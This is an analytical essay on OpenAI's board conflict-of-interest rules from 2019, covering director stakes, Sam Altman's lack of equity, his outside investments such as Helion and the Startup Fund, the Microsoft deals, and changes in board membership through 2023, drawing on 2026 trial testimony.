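Suppose a director owns shares in a company that sells chips to OpenAI LP. A large order would benefit the director and might commit the partnership to growing faster than the mission warrants. If the director has no stake in the partnership, neither of the 2019 rules applies. Article VII probably doesn't apply either, because the nonprofit is not a party to the order. The same would be true of a director who ran one of the partnership's customers and wanted lower prices or early access to a model. In both cases, only OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and the general duty of loyalty would apply.

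Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, described this problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. She said OpenAI defined independence as having no equity in OpenAI, but Altman had many interests in its partners. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that it was hard to call Altman independent of OpenAI in any commonsense way.

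OpenAI's bylaws already had a broader test. Article V barred staff and anyone with "a material financial interest in any entity doing business with this corporation" from the nonprofit's audit committee. Using the same test for votes on payouts would have excluded the three employees and any director with a large holding in one of the nonprofit's suppliers. As worded, it would not have covered directors' holdings in companies that dealt only with the partnership.

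The narrower rule is defensible, though. People who know enough about AI to supervise a laboratory often work for companies that trade with it, or invest in them. A ban on all such connections could have left the board with few people who understood its decisions. A stake in the partnership also creates conflicts more often than a stake in a supplier does. It affects almost every decision about money, while a stake in a supplier matters mainly when that supplier's contracts come up, so the other directors can deal with it case by case.

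The rules also did not cover salary or status, since neither counts as a stake. In 2020 the partnership and other affiliates paid Sutskever $298,372, and Altman and Brockman $55,108 each, not counting benefits. Zilis received $200,000 from the nonprofit. Salaries are arguably less of a concern than stakes, because they do not rise when the partnership pays out cash and these were small compared with what investors could earn. First-round investors' returns were capped at 100 times their money, so an investment of $1 million could return up to $100 million. But an executive's career and reputation also depend on the company's success, and no rule about equity can prevent a decision to hold back a product from damaging both.

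The stake limit also restricts how many directors can hold stakes, regardless of the stakes' size. A director with units worth $1,000 counts the same as one with units worth $30 billion. This was sensible enough in 2019, when nobody knew what the units would be worth, since counting directors doesn't require a valuation. It worked less well as the company grew, because the same two stakeholders had far more money at risk in each vote.

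The rules also do not clearly apply to a stake that a director expects to receive. OpenAI referred to directors who "hold" stakes "at one time", which suggests that only present holdings count. On that reading, a director who expected a grant of equity next year could vote on this year's payout policy. Section 144 had a similar gap. Rohrbacher and colleagues describe a director who approves a merger in the hope of becoming chief executive of the combined company. The section would not apply unless the director had a financial interest in the acquiring company. It is hard to write a good rule about hopes, but OpenAI could have covered stakes it had already promised.

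### Deciding what counts as a conflict

The voting exclusion depends on someone deciding that the interests of the limited partners and the mission "may conflict". Payouts are the only example OpenAI gave in stating the rule. Another fairly clear case is a merger with a like-minded organization to avoid a dangerous race, which OpenAI repeated in the announcement that it was willing to pursue even if investors received nothing. A product launch is harder to classify, because it brings in revenue and might increase risk, but management would probably say it serves the mission too. Counting every such decision as a conflict would leave directors with stakes very little to vote on, while counting only payouts would let them vote on nearly everything that determines how large the payouts will be.

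OpenAI's choice of "may conflict" can be defended as deliberately cautious. A fixed list of conflicted decisions would have gone out of date quickly, especially at a company then planning no commercial products. The weakness is that OpenAI named nobody to decide when the phrase applied. The directors could have voted on each case, but they would first have had to decide whether directors with financial stakes could take part in that vote.

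The tax returns describe a very light process. Directors had to disclose their interests once a year, and the chief operating officer gave an annual reminder about the conflict policy. That reminder already appears in OpenAI's *Schedule O* (2018), an attachment to that year's return. OpenAI gave the same description for 2020, so the arrival of outside investors had apparently not changed the procedure. The chief operating officer was badly placed to stop an executive from voting, since he or she reported to the chief executive and, as an employee, may well have held units.

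Directors seem to have relied largely on one another's judgment. At the 2026 trial a witness, apparently Brockman, testified that he first learned from the press that Zilis had children with Musk. He had trusted her to manage any potential conflict, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Her case involved a personal relationship rather than a stake in the partnership, but a director's stake could raise the same difficulty if a relative or a private fund held it.

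Even a director who acknowledged a conflict only had to give up the vote. The announcement did not require directors with stakes to leave the room, stay out of the discussion or let someone else prepare the papers. Brockman and Sutskever could explain to the outside directors why a payout would help the company recruit, and then abstain. The board needed to hear from them, since they knew the business far better than directors who spent three hours a week on it. But under a full recusal, they would have answered the board's questions and then left, so the others could talk without them.

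### Where the rules were written, and who could change or enforce them

OpenAI announced both rules without quoting or naming the document that contained them. They are not in the 2016 bylaws or the 2015 certificate of incorporation. OpenAI may have added them to a later version of either, to the partnership agreement, or to the conflict-of-interest policy, which Article VII requires directors to follow. OpenAI reported in 2020 that this policy was available on request.

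How binding the rules were depends on which document contained them. Under the Delaware Code, a certificate or bylaws can set qualifications for directors, so either would have suited the stake limit. The voting exclusion is harder to place, because the Code allows a certificate to give some directors more or less voting power than others, and the 2016 bylaws give each director one vote. If OpenAI put the exclusion only in a policy, a director with a stake who insisted on voting could have argued that the vote counted. The other directors could have replied that this director had promised to abstain, and that breaking the promise was a breach of duty.

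OpenAI could have avoided the argument over the votes of directors with stakes by sending every conflicted decision to a committee of directors without them. Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors in office could create such a committee and give it almost all of the board's powers. A similar committee of disinterested directors set pay in 2020.

The directors could also have changed the rules fairly easily. If the rules were in the bylaws, a majority of the directors, acting as members, could repeal them. On a board of eight, three directors with stakes would have needed only two other votes. If the rules were in a policy, a majority at an ordinary board meeting was probably enough. Investors' interests and the mission may conflict over whether to repeal the voting exclusion, so on a fair reading only directors without stakes could have voted on repealing it, but OpenAI did not say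 so. OpenAI had some reason to keep the rules flexible, because it had invented the structure and expected to revise it. If it had put the rules in the certificate, it could still have amended them, but each amendment would have required a formal filing with the state.

Investors and employees, who had signed contracts with the partnership, might have had a right to sue if the rules were in the partnership agreement. But the rules existed to control payments to investors and employees, so they had little reason to sue to stop a director from voting them more money.

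Donors had a better motive to enforce the rules, but it is doubtful that they had the legal right. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its founding vision. In 2026 the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about much more than directors' stakes, so it does not establish whether a donor could have enforced these rules. Still, Musk was the best-known donor and had ample money for lawyers, so his loss after years of litigation is not encouraging for other donors.

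The attorneys general of Delaware and California were in a stronger position, because they could have treated a stakeholder's vote on a payout as evidence of disloyalty to the charity. It is less clear whether they could have enforced the stake limit itself. In a May 2025 letter to both officials, Not For Private Gain (2025) listed the safeguards in OpenAI's structure. It described the fiduciary duty as enforceable by the attorneys general, but the independent majority only as a "commitment". Because board votes are private, an attorney general also might not have learned of a breach.

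As long as the board complied with the stake limit, directors without stakes outnumbered the stakeholders and could remove one from the board by signing a written consent. On a board of eight with three stakeholders, removal took five signatures, so all five directors without stakes would have had to sign unless one of the other two stakeholders joined them.

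## Why Sam Altman held no equity, and what that changed

Altman was chief executive of OpenAI LP and a director of the nonprofit that controlled it, but he took no units in the partnership. Founders very rarely forgo a stake in their company. He said he did so because the board needed a majority of directors who were independent of the company. Although he claimed to have "no equity", he did have a small indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran until 2019.

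### What Altman said about his stake

In March 2023 the news site Semafor reported that Altman had taken no equity when OpenAI created the partnership, according to the Sherbrooke Record's *Sam Altman didn't take any equity in OpenAI, report says* (2023). A month later Sutskever, then a director, confirmed in a talk that Altman had no equity but said that "the other founders do", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023).

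Altman held no equity in OpenAI so that a majority of the board would be independent of the company, according to Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that "I have no equity in OpenAI" and "I do this because I love it" (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024, *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*). On stage at a technology conference the next month, he said he stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount from an early investment through Y Combinator. He had wondered about taking a single share so that he would never have to answer the question about his equity again (Robison, 2023).

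Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote in December 2023 that "no equity" was "only half the truth" and that Altman should have disclosed his indirect stake (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Marcus was right about the Senate hearing, but Altman had publicly described the stake six months earlier.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, returned to the omission when he cross-examined Altman in May 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed he still had an indirect interest through Y Combinator. Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew, but that is a poor answer on this point because Altman had just admitted the interest. A better defense is that people in startups usually use "equity" to mean shares or units, and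 Altman had neither. But a senator trying to find out whether he would profit from OpenAI's success would have wanted to know about Y Combinator too.

OpenAI's own account also has a gap. *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company* (Burleigh, 2025) describes a "quite insignificant" indirect stake that Altman once had through a venture fund backed by the investment firm Sequoia and associated with Y Combinator. An OpenAI spokesperson had said that he had already sold it. But Altman confirmed in court in 2026 that he had an interest, so he most likely had two and sold only one.

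Altman also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start and later gave its early employees equity interests of his own, worth "a multiple of that". These were probably interests in other companies, since the nonprofit had no shares.

### How much the Y Combinator interest is worth

Altman has not published his share of Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI. Gruber, relying on one unnamed source, puts the whole stake at about 0.6 percent of the company, or just over $5 billion at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion. A 1 percent share of that stake would be worth about $51 million, and a 0.1 percent share about $5 million.

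When Altman called the interest immaterial in 2023, OpenAI was valued at $27 billion, roughly a thirtieth of the 2026 figure. On the same assumptions, and ignoring dilution by later investors, a 1 percent share would have been worth about $1.6 million then, so "immaterial" was a fair word for a very rich man to use. It is harder to defend now, although even $51 million would be little more than 1 percent of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes attributes to him.

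### Counting the directors

Altman's explanation depends on how many other directors held stakes. Sutskever's remark about "the other founders" covers both himself and Brockman. Altman likewise testified that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, according to the live blog by Lopatto and Field (2026). The rule announced in 2019 allowed a minority of directors to have a financial interest in OpenAI, and two did, so Fortune's (2023) report during the crisis that no director could have one is almost certainly wrong.

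The table counts only stakes that directors owned personally. The row for seven directors is hypothetical.

| Board | Stakeholders without Altman | Stakeholders if Altman had taken units | Most the stake limit allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019, eight directors | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seven directors | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| November 2023, six directors | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The stake limit would have allowed Altman to take units in 2019, because he would have been the third stakeholder among eight directors, still a minority. By November 2023 the board had only six directors, and a third stakeholder would have been one too many, so his explanation is literally true only of the smaller board.

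It still makes sense as a precaution. Three stakeholders among eight directors would have left OpenAI no room to add another or to lose two outsiders. A June 2024 press article, republished by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2024), gives a slightly different version of his reason. It reports that he "wished to limit the number of board directors with shares", without suggesting that the rule forced him to hold none.

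OpenAI could also have stayed within the limit if it had kept at least seven directors in office, or if Altman had taken equity and left the board. By giving up the equity instead, he kept his seat and a vote on every subject, including payouts.

If indirect stakes also count, Hoffman would have been the third and last director allowed one in 2019, and giving Altman units would have put the board in breach immediately. That makes Altman's explanation look stronger. But his interest through Y Combinator would then count too, if he already had it in 2019. He would have been the fourth stakeholder of eight that year, and the third of six in 2023, without owning any units.

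That count supports the narrow reading of the stake limit, unless OpenAI ignored very small holdings. Ignoring them would have been reasonable, because Y Combinator has invested in many startups and many conflict-of-interest policies exempt minor holdings in diversified funds. But OpenAI didn't announce an exemption in 2019, or a size above which an indirect interest would count.

### A vote on other people's payouts

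Altman had no stake under OpenAI's test, so he counted as disinterested and could vote on payments to investors and to the employees who reported to him. Suppose the board of November 2023 voted on a payout and needed only a majority of the eligible directors. Brockman and Sutskever could not vote, which would leave Altman and three outside directors. The payout would need three votes, so Altman would need two of the outside directors to agree with him.

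If Altman had owned units and lost his vote, the three outsiders would have decided alone, and two of them could have approved the payout. Two outsiders must also agree when Altman votes in favor and everyone takes part, so his vote makes approval easier only when an outsider is missing. If two outsiders attend and the board counts only eligible directors who are present, Altman and one of them can approve the payout over the other's objection. Without Altman's vote, both outsiders would have to agree.

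Altman's vote against a payout is more powerful, because all three outsiders would have to support the payout for it to pass over his objection. If the board needed a majority of everyone present, as the 2016 bylaws provide, and all six directors attended, the payout would need four votes. Only four directors could vote, so Altman could block it by himself.

Altman held no units, but he still had an interest in the result, because a payout could help him keep researchers and please investors whose money he would need again. American stock exchanges do not treat a company's chief executive as an independent director, even one who owns no shares. OpenAI's test for independence was much easier to pass, and it gave Altman a formal power that Brockman, who had a similar job but a large stake, did not have.

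### The OpenAI Startup Fund

In late 2021 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund to invest in other AI companies. Altman, not OpenAI or the nonprofit, legally owned the fund, according to securities filings cited in Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). Its outside limited partners included Microsoft. Investors had committed $175 million by May 2023, and the fund's holdings included the video editor Descript and the legal software company Harvey.

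The directors seem to have learned by accident that Altman owned the fund. At a gathering, entrepreneurs and investors asked D'Angelo, an outside director, about possible conflicts of interest. He then asked other board members how the fund worked, and in the exchange that followed "we learned that Sam was the owner of the fund", according to deposition testimony quoted by Rude Vulture. Rude Vulture is not a strong source, but the quotation comes from a court record, and Axios had already established who owned the fund.

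OpenAI told Axios in February 2024 that it had wanted to start quickly, that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way "due to our structure", and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. At the 2026 trial, Altman said he had held the general partner's position because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and giving it to any of the others would have had bad tax consequences. The two explanations are compatible, but neither explains why a company belonging to the nonprofit could not have owned the fund, as OpenAI GP did for the partnership, or why the directors had to find out from one another.

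Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. A spokesperson had earlier told Fortune (2024) that he would get no financial benefit from it and that he held no profit participation units, the equity-like pay that OpenAI gave employees. No public evidence contradicts either statement. But a fund's owner can have a lot of control without taking any profit, and influence over which startups get money is valuable to someone who also invests in startups.

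Axios raised the more practical problem that Altman might have kept a fund carrying OpenAI's name if his dismissal by the board three months earlier had lasted. Axios asked whether any contract would have prevented this, and OpenAI did not answer. In April 2024, more than two years after the fund's launch, the company announced that Altman no longer owned it.

Neither of the 2019 rules applied to the fund, because it was not a stake in the partnership. The nonprofit's annual disclosure procedure should have revealed it. If the directors learned of it from D'Angelo's questions, either Altman had not disclosed it or nobody had passed the disclosure on to them.

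### Companies that did business with OpenAI

Altman's other investments created larger conflicts. During the 2026 trial, Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The largest was about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that Altman had suggested to OpenAI's board as a partner in late 2022. He also held $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on aging.

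In one such deal, OpenAI agreed in 2019, the year it announced the rules, to spend $51 million on chips from Rain AI, a startup in which Altman had reportedly invested, according to Gizmodo. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* reports that OpenAI later bought patents from the startup after an acquisition fell through.

The size of a deal doesn't reliably show how large a conflict of interest it creates. Molo questioned Altman about a $10 billion computing contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. He would have gained another $3.2 million if the contract had doubled Cerebras's value, while a doubling of Helion's value would have gained him $1.7 billion.

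Altman said he disclosed his conflicts and recused himself. Asked what recusal meant in the case of Helion, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. Under that definition, a recused executive can still propose a partner, argue for it and help negotiate.

Altman could have gained from OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit in May 2024 through his Reddit shares. They had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public earlier that year, so a 5 percent rise in the price would have been worth about $30 million to him. He still took part in the negotiations. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. Other people were in the room, and the board would approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard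 corporate recusal".

If the directors knew about his shares and actually examined the terms, this was a defensible way to handle the conflict. But it was hardly a recusal in the usual sense, because whoever negotiates a deal decides which terms reach the board. Directors who see only the final version can't easily tell whether a tougher negotiator would have paid less.

On 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman asking for documents on conflicts of interest. It said it wanted to ensure that nobody was using charitable donations for purposes such as "artificially increasing the market value of other companies" in which an executive might have an interest. Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before any public offering. These requests and accusations are not findings that Altman broke a rule.

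### Whether it made him more independent

Altman gave up far more money than the interests he kept were worth. An investor told Goldman and colleagues that founders in Altman's position often have about 7 percent of their company. At the May 2026 valuation, 7 percent of OpenAI would be worth nearly $60 billion before dilution, while his holdings in Helion, Stripe and Retro Biosciences were worth about $2.6 billion in total. Whatever else influenced him, he had far less to gain from a higher OpenAI valuation than Brockman, whose stake was worth $30 billion.

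The units offered in 2019 were less tempting than ordinary shares because their returns were capped. Sutskever compared them to a bond, which is gone once the company has paid it off. But people who joined early had higher caps, so a founder's stake could still have become very valuable, and nobody in 2019 could be sure that the cap would last.

Having no equity in OpenAI could also make outside conflicts of interest slightly worse. Suppose an executive owns a third of a supplier, and OpenAI overpays it by $99 million. His share of that is $33 million. If he has no stake in OpenAI, he loses nothing, while if he owns 7 percent, he loses about $7 million and still comes out $26 million ahead. Equity would have reduced the temptation without removing it, so the board would have needed a rule about suppliers either way.

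Investors had a simpler objection, since they usually want a chief executive to lose personally if the company does badly. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture capital firm S32, told Goldman and colleagues that "you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest". But the nonprofit might one day have to ask the chief executive to forgo a profit, so for the nonprofit it was an advantage that his income did not depend on the share price. Both views rest on the assumption that equity changes how executives behave.

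In June 2023, Altman said that he got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, including impact and access to interesting conversations. Paul Graham, the Y Combinator co-founder who had been his mentor, offered two explanations for why Altman worked without equity: he probably had enough money already, and "he likes power". Asked in September 2026 whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true" and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*).

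Someone with those motives might refuse to release a profitable product that looked dangerous, or might equally rush to release it because being first would increase OpenAI's influence and his own. The 2019 rules treated financial stakes as the most likely source of bias in a director's judgment. That is reasonable for most investors, but the rules were much less useful for a chief executive who was already rich and wanted to have a lasting influence.

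### The 2024 talks and Altman's position now

In September 2024, while OpenAI was planning to change its structure, news reports said it was considering giving Altman a 7 percent stake. The stake would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. Altman told employees there were no plans for a "giant equity stake", according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also told them that investors were worried that he had no equity. A source told Goldman and colleagues that Altman was resisting, arguing that investors who did not understand his motivation should not invest.

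Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, confirmed that the directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would help the company and its mission, but said they had settled on no figures and made no decision. This fits Altman's denial if he meant that nobody had agreed to anything.

The limit on directors' stakes would not have prevented the grant. Brockman and Sutskever had left the board in November 2023, so Altman would have been the only director known to own a personal stake. That was well within the limit for a board of eight or nine. His original reason for going without equity had largely disappeared. The voting exclusion would have cost him his vote on payouts, but the other directors could still have decided them.

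Altman had still received no equity by August 2025, when his salary was $76,001. In a September 2026 interview, he said that he had no direct stake, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through Y Combinator. He said he wished he had taken the stock, because most people do not think about money the way he does and his lack of equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing".

Some of that distrust came from Altman's investments and from what he left out of his Senate testimony. A modest stake would have been easier to explain if he had disclosed it from the start and had no vote on payouts. The 2019 rules allowed such a stake as long as the board had at least seven members.

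## 2019 to mid-2023: the rules in use

Between 2019 and mid-2023, OpenAI took three investments from Microsoft, considered buying electricity from a company Altman partly owned, and kept a director who had children with Musk. The 2019 rules covered few of the conflicts that came up. OpenAI does not publish its board minutes, so the evidence about who voted comes mainly from testimony at the 2026 trial.

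### Microsoft's first investment

OpenAI announced in July 2019 that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the partnership, according to a motion OpenAI (2025) filed in Musk's lawsuit. Hoffman had the most obvious conflict of interest. He had joined Microsoft's board in March 2017, as Fortune (2017) reported, and his charitable foundation was already an investor in OpenAI LP.

The 2019 rules did not clearly stop Hoffman from voting. His seat on Microsoft's board was not a stake in the partnership, and on the narrow reading neither was his foundation's holding. Article VII of the bylaws covered only the nonprofit's own contracts, not Microsoft's investment in the partnership. On the wide reading, Hoffman had a stake and should have stayed out of any vote on Microsoft's profit cap, because a higher cap would have left less for the nonprofit.

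Hoffman later wrote that OpenAI and its board had always monitored his involvement for conflicts, according to Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*. His own account does not establish whether he abstained in 2019. It is also unclear whether Brockman and Sutskever voted. They very probably held units, which were worth little unless the partnership could pay for its research.

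The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out that a backer as large as Microsoft would normally get a board seat. OpenAI did not give Microsoft one, but a member of Microsoft's board also sat on OpenAI's board until early 2023.

In April 2020, nine months after the investment, OpenAI changed the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, replacing a promise to "seek to open source technology" when applicable with a promise only to "seek to distribute it". OpenAI quotes both versions but doesn't explain the change. Technology that anyone can copy is hard to sell, so investors' interests arguably might have conflicted with the mission here. It is unknown whether the directors treated the decision as a possible conflict.

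### When Shivon Zilis joined

It is not certain which eight people were directors in July 2019. OpenAI named Zilis as a director in its announcement of 11 March 2019. But Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which reconstructs the membership from archived web pages and tax filings, reports that OpenAI's home page that day listed Sue Yoon instead. Yoon's LinkedIn profile dates her service from September 2018 to November 2019.

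The tax returns also suggest that Zilis joined later. The yearly lists in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* include Yoon but not Zilis for 2019, and Zilis but not Yoon for 2020. The returns normally include anyone who served for part of a year. The 2021 return, for example, lists both Karnofsky and Helen Toner, who joined around the time he left. Local News Matters, in its coverage of Zilis's 2026 testimony, also gives 2020 as the year she joined.

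The returns are not perfect. OpenAI left Hoffman off the 2018 list, although his LinkedIn profile has him on the board from that March. For Zilis, 2020 is the better starting date, although Musk's lawyers have dated her membership from March 2019, perhaps relying on the announcement. OpenAI may have invited her by then, announced her too early and given her the seat only after Yoon left. Yoon therefore probably took part in any vote on Microsoft's first investment. Neither woman is known to have held units, so the number of directors with stakes is the same either way.

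### The 2023 Microsoft deal

Microsoft invested again in 2021. In 2023 it put in another $10 billion and obtained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Zilis, who left the board in March 2023, testified that she voted to approve the 2023 contract. How the other directors voted is unclear.

The voting exclusion clearly covered a deal that set Microsoft's returns, so Brockman and Sutskever should have abstained. Altman could vote because he held no units. Hoffman announced his departure in March, but his LinkedIn profile dates it to January, so he may already have left. If he was still a director when the board voted, he had the same conflict as in 2019, with ten times as much money involved.

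David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert witness for Musk that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the deal without properly evaluating what it got in return, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its job.

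Schizer's answer is reasonable, since a large stake does not prove that the directors bargained well. But he had not valued OpenAI's intellectual property, so he could not show how much the nonprofit lost. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the deal was fair. Perfect compliance with the voting exclusion would not have settled it either, because directors with no financial stake of their own can still accept a bad price.

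Zilis changed her view of the deal after the events of November 2023. According to The Verge's *Zilis said that the fallout from Altman’s 2023 ouster changed her view* (2026), she recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean complete control and called it "terrifying". She was speaking with hindsight, but she may have underestimated Microsoft's influence when she voted.

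### Helion

In late 2022 Altman asked the board to explore working with Helion, a fusion company, and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters. He had chaired Helion's board since 2015 and put $375 million of his own money into its $500 million funding round in 2021, GeekWire reports. Brockman was also an investor. Helion had not yet shown that it could produce power at scale.

Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests to the board and did not vote, according to Zilis's testimony. The 2019 rules did not require either step, because a stake in Helion was not a stake in the partnership. The directors were correctly following ordinary conflict-of-interest practice, at least formally.

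Even so, Zilis said the proposal gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach and was unlike the other deals she had seen as a director. In live coverage of the trial, Field and Lopatto (2026) quote her asking why OpenAI would want to place a "major bet on a speculative technology".

She objected to how the proposal had reached the board, which an abstention could not fix. Altman had chosen the supplier and recommended it before he withdrew. The remaining directors could reject the proposal, but they depended on OpenAI's management, which Altman ran, for any comparison with other sources of power. He testified that securing energy and computing took up "a huge percentage" of his time. Under a stricter procedure, someone else would have assessed several suppliers before the board heard about Helion.

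There was a reasonable case for the deal even though Altman had invested in Helion. OpenAI expected to need enormous amounts of electricity, and Microsoft has also agreed to buy power from Helion, starting in 2028.

It is unclear what the board approved while Zilis was a director. Helion and OpenAI signed their first agreement only in 2024, a year after she left, so any earlier vote probably concerned a proposal or permission to negotiate. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign. By May 2026, OpenAI had not bought any power from Helion. The trial coverage does not show whether Altman and Brockman left the room during the earlier discussions, how large Brockman's investment was, or whether anyone independent checked the price.

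### Zilis and Musk

Zilis had worked for Musk at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink. She had also known OpenAI's founders since its early days, when she advised them without pay for 10 hours a week. When Musk left the board in 2018, she asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or begin to distance herself. He preferred that she stay close. Altman later invited her to join the board.

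In 2021 Zilis had twins with Musk through in vitro fertilization, and they agreed to keep his fatherhood confidential. In July 2022 a media outlet told her it was about to publish the story, and she then told Altman and Brockman. Brockman apparently testified that he first learned of it from the press, though the two accounts may differ only by hours. In both accounts, the board learned of it because a journalist had found out. The board considered whether Zilis could remain a director and decided that she could.

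Neither of the 2019 rules applied to her, even if a director had to count the holdings of a child's other parent, because Musk had no stake in the partnership. In March 2019, he had asked Altman to "be explicit" about that in public. The risk was that she would pass confidential information to Musk or put his interests first. That risk was real, because he had considered hiring OpenAI employees away for Tesla.

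In July 2022 the directors had just learned that Zilis had kept a serious conflict from them for months. They had some grounds for keeping her on the board, but most of the evidence in her favor came later or rested on her word. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was a director. She also voted for the 2023 Microsoft contract, evidently against Musk's wishes, since he later called it the moment when the other founders "stole the charity". It is not known who voted on whether she could stay, whether she took part, or whether the board set any conditions, such as keeping her out of discussions about Musk's companies.

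Companies related to the nonprofit also paid Zilis $75,000 in 2022, and paid the same amount to Will Hurd, another outside director, according to ProPublica. The other outside directors received nothing. Zilis and Hurd were therefore taking money from the group of companies they supervised, though the payments were modest and directors' fees are normal.

### How the board shrank from nine directors to six

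Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer, joined the board in May 2021. Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, followed in September. Karnofsky left that fall because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor, with her brother Dario, a former research director at OpenAI. Toner had worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, so Loeber infers that he chose her as his successor. But a reader who commented on the timeline disputes that he could have given her the seat. Under the 2016 bylaws, the directors would have had to elect her together.

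Three outside directors left in 2023. Hoffman said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest because his venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding startups that paid for OpenAI's tools. He had also co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI (Malay Mail, 2023). He was privately unhappy about leaving, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023), whose sources said Altman had asked him to leave and insisted on it.

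Altman could not remove a director by himself, but he persuaded Hoffman, one of the directors who supervised him as chief executive, to leave without a vote. His reason was sound, since Hoffman had helped found a company that made a rival chatbot. But D'Angelo stayed, even though his company, Quora, was developing Poe, a chat service that used OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. Loeber considers D'Angelo's conflict more direct than Hoffman's. There was no rule on competing businesses, so the outcome depended on who raised the matter and how hard they pushed.

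Zilis resigned on 23 March 2023 without a public explanation. The same comment on Loeber's timeline, citing press reports, attributes her resignation to Musk's increasingly open attacks on OpenAI rather than to news of the children, which had come out earlier. Hurd resigned on 13 July to run for president. Federal law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns. The ban does not cover a director's own candidacy, so it did not require him to resign, but it gave him and OpenAI a good reason to part.

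In the table, the narrow count of stakeholders includes only Brockman and Sutskever. The wide count adds Hoffman and Altman, although Altman may not yet have had his Y Combinator interest in 2019.

| Date | Change | Directors | Stakeholders, narrow count | Stakeholders, wide count | Most the limit allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Partnership announced | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| November 2019 | Yoon leaves | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
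| 2020 | Zilis joins | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| May 2021 | Hurd joins | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| September 2021 | Toner joins | 10, if Karnofsky was still there | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fall 2021 | Karnofsky leaves | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| January or March 2023 | Hoffman leaves | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| March 2023 | Zilis leaves | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| July 2023 | Hurd leaves | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The board complied throughout on the narrow count, which OpenAI probably used, but it had reached the limit by July 2023. Hurd's departure put it in breach on the wide count, although no director had acquired a new stake.

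All three directors who left in 2023 were outsiders. Their departures took the board from six outsiders and three employees at the start of the year to three of each by mid-July. The remaining outsiders were D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley, and the employees were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The limit on directors' stakes did not prevent this change, because under that limit Altman was counted with the outsiders.

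### Why the seats stayed empty

Musk left the board in February 2018, and D'Angelo filled the vacancy that April. In 2023, however, nobody replaced Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd, although Semafor reported that Altman had been trying to add directors. According to the comment on Loeber's timeline, which again cites press reports, the directors had reached a stalemate over candidates.

The board could easily deadlock over new directors. The 2016 bylaws required a majority of the directors present to elect one, so with six present, a candidate needed four votes. If the three employees and the three outsiders disagreed about a candidate, that candidate could not be elected. A new director could also decide later votes between the two groups, including votes on further directors, so each group had a strong reason to refuse the other's candidates.

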